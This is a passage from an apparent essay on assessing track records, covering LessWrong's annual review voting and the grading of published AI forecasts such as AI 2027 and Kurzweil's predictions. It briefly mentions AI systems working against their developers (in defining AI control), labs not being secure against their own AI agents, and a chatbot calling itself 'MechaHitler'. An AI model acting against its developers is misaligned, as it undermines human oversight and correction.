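Strong votes use many points, so a voter has a reason to save them for the posts that mattered most. If someone uses more points than they have, the system scales down all their votes. Negative votes use as many points as positive votes of the same strength. In the first review, one person used 465 points on a single vote of −30 against a post called "Realism about Rationality".

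Few people have read enough posts to use the whole budget. A voter who gives a 9 to each of five favourite posts has used only 225 points. One user objected that such a large budget gives the most active readers more influence.

Voters can also save points by lowering all their votes by the same amount. Suppose a voter likes nine of 50 posts and gives each of them a 10, which takes 495 points. Giving those nine posts a 9 and the other 41 a −1 keeps the same gap of ten between the two groups but takes only 446. After the first review, one author admitted to having subtracted two from all of their votes, partly for this reason, and thought that purely selfish voting would have gone further. Most voters hadn't noticed this tactic, as the average vote was well above zero.

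### Whose votes count for more

At first, only users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate posts or vote. Karma is the score users build up when others vote for their posts and comments. Later, anyone who had registered before the year under review could vote, but votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much.

Raemon (2024), in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, called that cutoff arbitrary and proposed a sliding scale. A user's vote would count once at 500 karma, twice at 1,000, three times at 2,000 and four times at 4,000. In that review and the next, the organizers multiplied each review vote by the weight of the user's "strong" votes elsewhere on the site, which also grows with karma.

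The extra weight is meant to favour people who have shown good judgement over a long time, though Raemon admits that karma is a messy way to identify them. Karma comes from other LessWrong users' approval, so the people whose writing the community already likes have the most say in which posts the review honours.

The presentation has also become less neutral. In the first review, the organizers hid authors' names on the voting page and meant to show posts in random order. They have since given more priority to helping voters navigate the list. Raemon wondered whether hiding names was still worthwhile, since voters see who wrote a post when they open it.

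### How many people take part

Ben Pace, another organizer, reported the results of the first review in *2018 Review* (2020). Participation has grown since that review. The latest completed review covered posts from 2024 and ended in February 2026.

| | Posts from 2018 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | About 1,500 | 4,826 |
| Posts in the final vote | 75 | 196 |
| Voters | 59 | 363 |
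| People who wrote reviews | 39 | 94 |

Users nominated 671 of the 2024 posts, or 14%. Of these, 196 reached the end of the process with at least one review and a positive vote total. The organizers selected 50 of them, about 1% of that year's posts. These figures provide a much better denominator than most mistakes pages or lists of successful grants do.

Only 135 of the 363 people who voted in the latest review did so on six or more of the 196 posts, so the number of voters makes the review look more thorough than it was.

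In the first review, 17 people voted on the typical post. Pace calculated that two or three people casting moderately strong votes could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about ten places, and he trusted the ranking only to within about that margin. A technical mistake also caused posts to appear in a fixed order for the first half of the voting period, and 15% to 30% more people voted on the posts near the top of the list. These problems cast little doubt on the very highest places, but a post that finishes 45th may be no better than one that finishes 55th, even in the voters' own opinion.

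Reviews have been harder to get than votes. At one point in the first annual review, 32 people had written 82 reviews, 24 of them by authors reviewing their own posts. One user suggested that reviewing an old post earns less prestige than writing a new one. The same user thought many posts are hard to review because they consist of one or two big ideas and an explanation of them.

AI was already prominent in the first review, as the subject of 20 of the 75 posts in the final vote (27%) and at least six of the top 15. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) gives the totals after the nomination phase for posts from 2022, and the top six were all about AI. The organizers announced the 2024 winners as a single ranking, so there is no equally simple count for them.

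Some users worry that AI posts will crowd out posts on other subjects. One pointed out that a reader who cares only about AI could give a 1 to every AI post and a −1 to every other post, widening the gap between hundreds of pairs of posts while using relatively few voting points. The same user found many AI posts too technical to judge. An organizer replied that if AI posts took, for example, 40 of the top 50 places, the team would very likely publish a separate list of 25 posts on other subjects.

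The seven reviews so far have opened between 21 November and 5 December, according to LessWrong's index. Searches in early December 2026 found no announcement of a review of 2025 posts, though it would hardly be late yet.

### Do reviewers check whether a post was right?

LessWrong suggests that reviewers ask four questions: whether a post still affects their thinking or actions after a year, whether its claims still seem valuable or interesting, whether later work or criticism has invalidated it, and what follow-up they would like to see. Only the third is mainly about error. Raemon adds others, including whether a post's claims are accurate and whether a reviewer can test any of them. But in Raemon's example of an especially helpful review, the reviewer has sent the post to about seven people and it helped them understand something.

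Reviewers may also be trying to do different jobs. *Some open questions and meandering thoughts*, a discussion of what reviews are for, distinguishes three: judging whether a post meets the site's standards, helping the post's author improve it, and placing it among related ideas. It predicts that reviewers will mix these up.

The latest review included John Wentworth's postmortem on the whole field of AI alignment. He complained about "streetlighting", or working on problems because they are easy to study, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. A reviewer who had paid the post little attention in 2024 found much of it insightful on rereading, but gave it a 4 instead of a 9 because they disagreed with part of how Wentworth framed the problem. They argued for a positive vote because the field's health matters so much that the post would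 be very important if it was true. That is a sensible reason to read the post, but it isn't evidence that alignment researchers avoid the hard problems.

Another reviewer came closer to checking a strategy against experience. The reviewer now considered a 2024 post by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, far less valuable than people had thought at the time. The reviewer didn't dispute the post's factual statements, but argued that Ngo and many LessWrong users had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue once it was prominent in politics, at least without deep changes to the American electoral system. This criticism is useful to a planner because it identifies an assumption that the strategy needed. It is still one person's reading of American politics, and another reviewer could reasonably disagree.

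Many reviews discuss a post's influence. Max Harms wrote a series on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. One reviewer supported the series partly because they had thought and written more about it than about all the other LessWrong posts of 2024 combined. A series can have that effect on a careful reader whether or not its proposal would work.

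Reviewers can assess a claim better when it is specific and one of them has direct knowledge of it. A post about enhancing human biology said that scientists could now perform iterated meiosis, which means repeating in the laboratory the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. A reviewer who works on the technique wrote that the claim had been premature and that, as of early 2026, their own method still wasn't ready. Few claims about AI strategy are as easy to check. The organizer who opened the latest review similarly said that even when other people can repeat an AI experiment, it is often unclear how much it reveals about whether and how AI might kill everyone.

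In a side experiment in January 2021, a user posted credence polls on 26 claims from posts in the review, asking readers how likely each claim was to be true. These polls measure belief in a claim separately from admiration for the post that contains it. Readers' answers could also be scored for accuracy if someone later established which claims were true.

### Looking for the best posts or the worst

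A commenter on the latest review proposed an "anti-review", which would look for posts that many people had loved but that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. The commenter compared the existing process to a common error in the Wason selection task, a psychological test in which people tend to look for cases that fit a rule and neglect those that could disprove it. The commenter acknowledged that a public contest to find the worst post could turn nasty.

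Someone replied that readers can already use the review to find posts that were popular but didn't last, by taking the posts with the most upvotes and removing the ones that did well in the review. They added that an obvious fad won't get a thorough review, but that this is fine if everyone already knows it was a fad.

This method would produce a very long list. In the first review, the correlation between a post's karma and its review score was only 0.355, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Many popular posts therefore did poorly, and error is only one possible reason. A post might have been about passing news, or too few voters might have read it. According to the user who did the calculation, the correlation rises to 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. If that is right, even a very low score may not reflect a post's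 content.

The organizers have disagreed about how much effort to spend on bad posts. During the review of 2022 posts, one of them wanted negative votes to help bring a post up for discussion. He expected users to vote against only 10 to 20 of that year's roughly 4,500 posts, and thought those would be at least 30 times as likely as an average post to deserve a review. One of his examples was "Simulators", a post about how language models work. He said that if every voter thought it was bad, it would be terrible not to review it, given its effect on later discussion. A colleague replied that lots of posts are bad and nobody can cover them all. Under the rules for the next two reviews, a post needed two positive votes.

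In practice this may exclude few important mistakes, since a famous post usually has at least two admirers. Critics then have to point out the mistakes. In January 2020 Raemon asked for more critics in *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, and the organizers offered $2,000 in prizes to reviewers, the same amount as to the top authors. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, won $300 for reviews of three posts, while the winning post's two authors received $200 each.

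### When criticism helps a post

A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, and a negative review counts. Someone who thinks an unreviewed post is bad may therefore do better not to review it. One user suggested letting reviewers mark a review as critical, so that it wouldn't help the post qualify. Otherwise, a critic would have to wait for someone else to praise the post and then respond.

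An organizer acknowledged the related problem that a new review puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it. The organizer wasn't sure this needed fixing and asked what others thought. The requirement for a positive vote total limits the damage, because a post that gets through on a hostile review still fails if most of the voting strength is against it. But the incentive still discourages critical reviews, which a strategist would most like to read.

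The organizers have done more to keep criticism visible after the vote. Raemon thought the biggest problem with earlier annual reviews was that people had too little reason to write thoughtful reviews of posts, partly because what they wrote soon disappeared from view. Since the annual review of 2023 posts, a review can appear beside a winning post on the "Best of LessWrong" page, but only if it has at least 10 karma. One of the leading posts that year was about AI control, an approach that tries to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. The page shows a dissent by Wentworth beside it, so a reader who skims the page learns that a prominent researcher disagrees, though not which side is right.

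### The same readers vote twice

Many of the people who vote in the review also made the posts popular. They can change their minds after a year, but they often share the assumptions that made a post persuasive. Outsiders who reject those assumptions are less likely to have accounts, and if they do, their votes probably carry little weight.

The results show a lot of disagreement within the community. In the first review, every post received at least five positive votes and all but one received at least one negative vote. Pace found these differences more interesting than the ranking. In the latest review, an organizer singled out Zack Davis for praise as the reviewer other users disagreed with most, and said at least one of his reviews had influenced the organizer's own vote. The community evidently tolerates dissent, but if nearly everyone has overlooked the same thing, the vote won't reveal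 it. Sandberg thought FHI might have had this problem.

Raemon sees the ranking as only about half of the review's purpose. The contest also gives people a reason to spend two months rereading and arguing, and the hope is that they will better understand how their ideas fit together. Nobody could test that with vote totals, and Raemon still wonders every November whether the review is worth the effort.

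### Betting on the winners

LessWrong has added prediction markets in which users bet on whether a recent post will finish in the top 50 in its annual review. These forecasts have fixed dates and outcomes that anyone can check, and the share of posts that reach the top 50 each year provides a baseline. Over time, the markets could show who is good at predicting which ideas LessWrong users will still value, but not who is good at recognizing true ideas, because those users' votes settle every bet.

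### The EA Forum's first decade

The Effective Altruism Forum borrowed the process in December 2021 to review everything published there before 2021. Its organizers wanted to know which posts had been valuable over their whole lifetime, since karma mostly reflects how people felt when a post came out. They gave negative votes clearer meanings than LessWrong's guidance does. A −1 meant a post was misleading, slightly harmful or very unimportant, and a −9 meant it had done more intellectual damage to effective altruism than almost anything else.

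By the last day of nominations, users had put forward 573 of the forum's more than 4,000 posts. Fourteen posts shared $10,000 in prizes, and reviewers received another $2,500. The top prize went to a post by Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, which argued that promoting economic growth could do far more good than the health and poverty programmes tested in randomized trials. None of the fourteen posts was mainly about AI.

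One of the prize-winning reviews came close to an audit. Kit Harris, who later helped launch a grantmaking programme on nuclear security, spent about two days on five posts by Luisa Rodriguez about nuclear war, comparing them with rougher models of his own. He reported that Rodriguez had set out her calculations concretely enough for readers to find the main errors in the first version, which she had since corrected. He also explained how her work had changed his mind about the risk that nuclear weapons alone would cause civilization to collapse everywhere. LessWrong reviewers could seldom examine an AI strategy post this way, because few such posts contain a model with numbers to check.

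Another prize went to Matthew Barnett for reviewing his own early warning about the coronavirus. He recalled staying silent for a while because so few people on respectable forums were predicting anything serious. His warning was right, so he had good reason to return to it in the review. People whose warnings had proved wrong had much less reason to nominate their old posts.

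## How well have published forecasts about AI held up?

Forecasts about AI progress can be compared with what happened, whereas LessWrong's reviews of old posts rely on users' judgment of which were valuable. Several forecasters have made predictions specific enough to check, and the oldest date from 2018.

### How the AI Futures Project graded its story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligent AI by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said its goal was predictive accuracy. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, though its median dates (those it thought equally likely to be too early or too late) were somewhat later.

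In February 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a pace to each of 15 numerical predictions from the early part of the story. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the story predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. As a rough example, OpenAI's market value was $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI took about six months, so its value grew at around a third of the predicted pace.

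The group can then apply the overall pace to the story's later dates. Full coding automation comes 1.75 years after the story begins. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 1.75 ÷ 0.65 = 2.7 years, which would put it in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it chose later dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on how the group averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives 58% to 66%, because computing power then counts as one category among several. The group preferred to average by category, although this made its own forecast look worse, for the sensible reason that it thinks computing power is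 a weaker indicator of AI progress than what companies achieve with it.

The grade for coding ability also depends on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's forecasting model in which AI outperforms human coders by March 2027. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for what readers saw in 2025, but the 1.04 figure is a better test of the underlying model.

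The predictions about "uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, scored poorly. After the story came out, METR published a trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down in early 2025. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of where uplift had started, and it now puts uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025. The real progress made during the year therefore added almost nothing to the score. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group explained that the low score mostly reflects this revised estimate of the level of uplift, not its rate of growth.

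The group also graded the story's prose, which leaves more room for opinion, and judged most of it on pace. It had expected AI agents to be impressive but unreliable, and called that prediction broadly accurate. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of no more than two months. It admitted that a long passage on how companies train models was already true when the story was published. It had also predicted no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The group called this only a potential counterexample, because Grok's behaviour was partly prompted and a footnote in the story had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted.

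### Where the story stands in late 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to update the story's dates, which would put automated coding in mid-2027. But it also changed the list of predictions, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these had been a clear miss. The group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best model reached 74.5%. Comparing the two gradings therefore can't show how much of the increase came from faster progress.

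The story's social and political predictions have been less accurate. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The poll the AI Futures Project had chosen showed no increase, although the group thinks AI has become more prominent and wonders whether it picked the wrong measure. The story also predicted that the Chinese government would have brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the group had seen no sign of this.

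AI revenue has been higher than the story predicted. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared many AI forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by September, when the story had the leading company at $38 billion. Anthropic's figure already exceeds the $55 billion that the story predicted for the end of 2026.

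Time horizons are well behind the forecast. In a typical run of the group's model at the story's pace, the 80% time horizon reached 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought it was on course for about six hours, a twentieth of that. Closing the gap would take about 17 months if time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

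The forecasters have also kept changing their own dates, pushing them back during 2025 and then bringing them forward. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he moved it to November 2027. Halstead's August median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, a spread of more than two years among three people who share a model and most of their evidence. Until August, they had not agreed whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They now assume no slowdown, but anyone grading the older dates will have to guess whether each forecaster allowed for one.

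### A survey with fixed questions

The AI Futures Project chose which of its own predictions to grade. The AI Digest survey of 421 people avoided this problem by giving everyone the same eleven questions in advance. The median forecast was too low on Cybench, the hacking test, but closer on the other four benchmarks:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
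| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting scores include results from o3, a model that OpenAI announced soon after the survey opened. It raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%.

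Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

A forecast of no change in public concern would have been more accurate than the median forecast. Simple rules like this also did well in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute attributes partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change worked poorly for benchmark scores and company revenues in 2025 because they were changing quickly.

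Another four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. The three settled forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. The outcomes also depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own models, and some respondents had expected it to avoid admitting to higher risks.

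AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and the respondents were not typical of AI experts. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between respondents who expected these machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. People can make the same forecast of next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing completely about how much those scores matter, so a planner can't use the survey to decide which group to believe about when such machines will arrive.

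### Ajeya Cotra's entry

Two of the forecasters whose accuracy Matthews praised took part in the survey. Cotra came third and Wildeford 14th.

Cotra graded her own entry using the outcomes the organizers had published, so she had little room to be generous. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The main exception was FrontierMath, where she registered her forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3's score. She did reasonably well on the risk ratings and expected somewhat too much public concern. She predicted about $17 billion in revenue, which was off by almost half, and wrote that she had "completely bombed" that question. She still ranked high because other people's errors were larger overall.

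For 2026 she made a wider set of predictions. She listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and five that she was about equally sure it would not. She also gave probabilities for extreme events, including 10% for near-complete automation of AI research and 0.5% for a loss of control that even the US military couldn't reverse. Readers can check her calibration on the ten tasks, but not on a single event with a 0.5% chance.

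Her 2026 forecasts have mostly been too low, the opposite of her errors on the 2025 benchmarks. Within about two months she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She had guessed that the best FrontierMath score would be around 80% by December, but according to Todd it was 94% by September. She had also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $110 billion in combined revenue by December, but the first two alone had reached $100 billion by July.

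One of the five tasks she thought AI was unlikely to do was write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction looks wrong, because in September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Her prediction about video games held up better. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her progress check from August, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, not far from what a ten-year-old would need. She had thought this likely. She delegated much of the scoring in that progress check to AI models.

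### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he tried to write the most plausible continuation of each year, but wasn't confident that every detail would happen. He used much the same method for *AI 2027*, and says the method worked better than he expected.

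Jonny Spicer, who had no part in writing the scenario, graded every prediction he found in its first three years. His results in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) were:

| Year described | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer's own totals for the last two columns are each one too low.) He marked 54% of the predictions fully correct, which is impressive for a detailed story written so early, and he had less reason than Kokotajlo to grade generously. The share of wrong predictions rose from about one in ten for 2022 and 2023 to almost one in three for 2024.

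A single number for the whole scenario doesn't show how different the predictions were. For example, Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 the hype would begin to fade because the unrealistic expectations of the previous two years had not come true. A grader has to decide how much the hype must fade for that prediction to count as correct. Spicer also had no baseline, such as another scenario from 2021 graded the same way, so his table can't show how much better Kokotajlo did than other informed people would have.

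### Outside scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would arrive by 2027. He also predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China.

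In March 2026, Jamie Harris published *How did Leopold do?*, an evaluation of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. Harris asked Anthropic's Claude to compare the essay's main claims with the evidence, and says the analysis is largely Claude's. The clearest miss was the prediction that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate in March was $60 billion.

Four months later the prediction looked much better, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them. Aschenbrenner was right almost to the month if he meant AI companies together, but still wrong if he meant a single company, since Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September. Harris had graded the prediction before it was due, in a year when revenue was growing severalfold.

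A reader of *How did Leopold do?* built a scorecard that stays up to date, and rated three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's claims as on track, one as wrong and two as still open. Another online scorecard, the AI Prophecy Index (2025), lists 22 of his predictions rather than six. The totals can differ because anyone who turns a long essay into a list of predictions has to choose how to divide it. Splitting a successful claim about computing power into five smaller ones would raise Aschenbrenner's score without adding evidence about his judgement.

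### Were forecasters too bold or too cautious?

Every year Jessica Taylor grades AI predictions whose dates have passed and collects new ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded 12 predictions about 2025 and judged one correct, one partly correct and ten wrong or mostly wrong. Nine of the ten overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for instance, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The tenth, Taylor's own prediction about a word puzzle, underestimated AI.

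Todd reached the opposite conclusion ten months later. He found that almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, with superforecasters and the public underestimating it most. He had made five formal forecasts for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The outcomes of three fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

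Much of the disagreement between Taylor and Todd comes from which forecasts they sampled. Taylor picks specific, mostly short-range predictions that she comes across, and warns that people who make notable predictions tend to expect impressive AI soon. Todd drew heavily on panels and surveys, where the organizers choose the questions and cautious people answer too. His data also covered most of 2026, when progress in mathematics was especially fast.

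The two also measure error differently. Taylor counts as a failure Aidan McLau's forecast, which gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published an AI solution to one about nine months after his deadline. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If forecasts are marked true or false, McLau was wrong and the researchers would not have been graded for decades, even though his date was far closer than theirs.

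The State of AI Report, which grades its predictions after a year, has also had a "miss" come true later. Its *Predictions* defends the strict deadline on the grounds that a prediction that can't be late isn't a forecast. For planning, it helps to know both how many forecasts came true on time and how many came true eventually. Todd's rule of thumb for the heads of AI companies is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

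### Rodney Brooks and the case for slowness

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has kept the longest record here. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

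Brooks's lists contain 43 predictions, some with several dates. For about four in five of the dates, he predicted that something would not happen before that year. Such predictions were informative in 2018, when companies were promising driverless taxis and Mars landings within a few years, but they can be wrong only if the event happens early. For example, Brooks predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would not be in use before 2028. He will be right whether they arrive in 2029 or 2060, and he now thinks they will arrive much later than 2028.

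*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), the latest update, from mid-2026, grades seven more predictions, most of them before they were due. In six of them, Brooks had predicted that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028, and he counted all six as correct. One was that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. In the seventh, he had predicted that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. The two companies in that business have both paused their flights, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

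Brooks also decides what his predictions meant. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get on and off in a major city before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks replies that people in remote control centres still step in to help the cars, so companies haven't delivered what they promised. He calls this kind of verdict "hemming and hawing", but still claims to have been accurate. His point about the remote staff is fair, but anyone who relied on him to predict when such taxis would be on the streets would have got the date wrong by years. For a related prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers, which makes it easier to prove him wrong, and he still expects to be right.

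He predicted that people would agree on AI's "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and in 2023 they settled on large language models. He says he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be.

After the 2026 update, Brooks has 19 of the original predictions left. Five are about things he doesn't expect before 2050, and the other 14 are due from 2030 onwards. He will stop publishing the long tables and will mention each remaining prediction when its date comes up.

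Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reports an even better score. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Taylor, grading independently, also marked one of Marcus's 2025 predictions correct. But according to Todd, when former Google head Eric Schmidt forecast in July 2025 that AI would soon be doing world-class mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Such remarks lower a forecaster's score only if someone includes them in the list of predictions to be graded.

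### Few forecasts about what reduces risk

The records differ in size and in who did the grading, but they cover much the same subjects:

| Record | Items | Grader | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, first grading | 15 numbers, plus passages of prose | The forecasters | Capabilities, computing power, company finances |
| AI Digest survey | 11 questions, 10 settled | The organizers | Five on capabilities, four on OpenAI's risk ratings, two on social effects |
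| Cotra's 2025 entry | The same 11 | Cotra, using the organizers' outcomes | The same |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | 35 | Spicer | Mainly capabilities, products and social effects |
| "Situational Awareness" | 6 in one tally, 22 in another | Outsiders, in Harris's case with Claude | Mainly capabilities, investment and geopolitics |
| Taylor's predictions for 2025 | 12 | Taylor | Mainly capabilities |
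| Brooks's 2018 predictions | 43 | Brooks | Capabilities and adoption |

The survey, Taylor's 12 graded predictions and Brooks's original 43 do not cover whether a particular policy or research method makes AI safer. The other records contain a few predictions that come close.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is secure against criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, partly because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. This comparison tests a prediction about whether companies will take a precaution, but not how much the precaution would help.

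Aschenbrenner's claim about open models matters more to strategy. He argued that AI companies should guard their secrets because this would give the United States a lasting lead, and he expected open models to fall behind. The reader's scorecard marks that prediction as wrong, since the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the leading models. If rivals can catch up that quickly, secrecy gains much less time than he hoped. Secrecy could still be worthwhile despite this one failed prediction.

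Taylor's list of predictions that are not yet due includes one by Gordon Worley, who gives about a 70% chance that people will fail to "solve steering" by around 2030 and so be unable to build AGI. The prediction assumes that progress in AI depends on progress in controlling it, an assumption that matters a great deal for planning. Someone would have to define "solve steering" before the prediction could be scored.

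One of the five predictions Brooks added in 2025 for the decade to 2036 comes closest to a forecast about safety measures. He expects that language models that can explain which data led to their outputs will be the key to avoiding "annoying/dangerous/stupid" uses, and that developers will surround models with mechanisms to restrict them. He hasn't defined "key" or set a measure of danger, so when the prediction comes due he will have to judge for himself whether it came true.

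## How much can a strategist infer from a past record?

Brooks will judge in 2036 whether his own prediction about safer language models came true, and Open Philanthropy's staff mostly scored their own forecasts. A strategist using such records needs some idea of how much the grades would change if someone else gave them. Ray Kurzweil's technology forecasts and the World Bank's project ratings help in estimating this, because each has a self-grade and an outside grade.

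### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil is an inventor who argues that information technology improves along predictable exponential curves. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made detailed predictions about the world of 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure he still quoted in an interview with Fortune (2017).

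Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at FHI, recruited volunteers to grade the same predictions and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group worked separately through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for voluntary work.

| Grader | True or mostly true | Gap from Kurzweil's own figure |
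|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 44 points |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 56 points |

Some of the gap comes from generous readings. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as true because people clipped iPods to their blouses and carried phones in their pockets. He had also predicted telephones that translate speech. None were on sale in mid-2009, but apps that did this had become popular by December. Armstrong told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. He was more lenient about dates and accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011.

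The rest of the gap has less to do with bias. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently, and one reader pointed out that if three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, Kurzweil might count one failure where the volunteers count four. Kurzweil's own count of predictions has also changed. In an earlier self-assessment, which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he found 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 (94%) as correct or essentially correct.

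Outside graders can disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with Kurzweil. Armstrong had first graded ten predictions himself and found five at least weakly true. A reader put the success rate for the same ten at 10% to 20%, because he required every part of a prediction to hold. So the 44-point gap between Kurzweil's grade and the outside grade doesn't measure his bias alone, although every outside grade was far below his own.

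Armstrong still thought Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He argued that getting even 30% right would be much better than chance, since few of these predictions had as much as a 50% chance of coming true. A strategist could reasonably take Kurzweil's forecasts seriously while ignoring his own grading of them.

### Ratings at the World Bank

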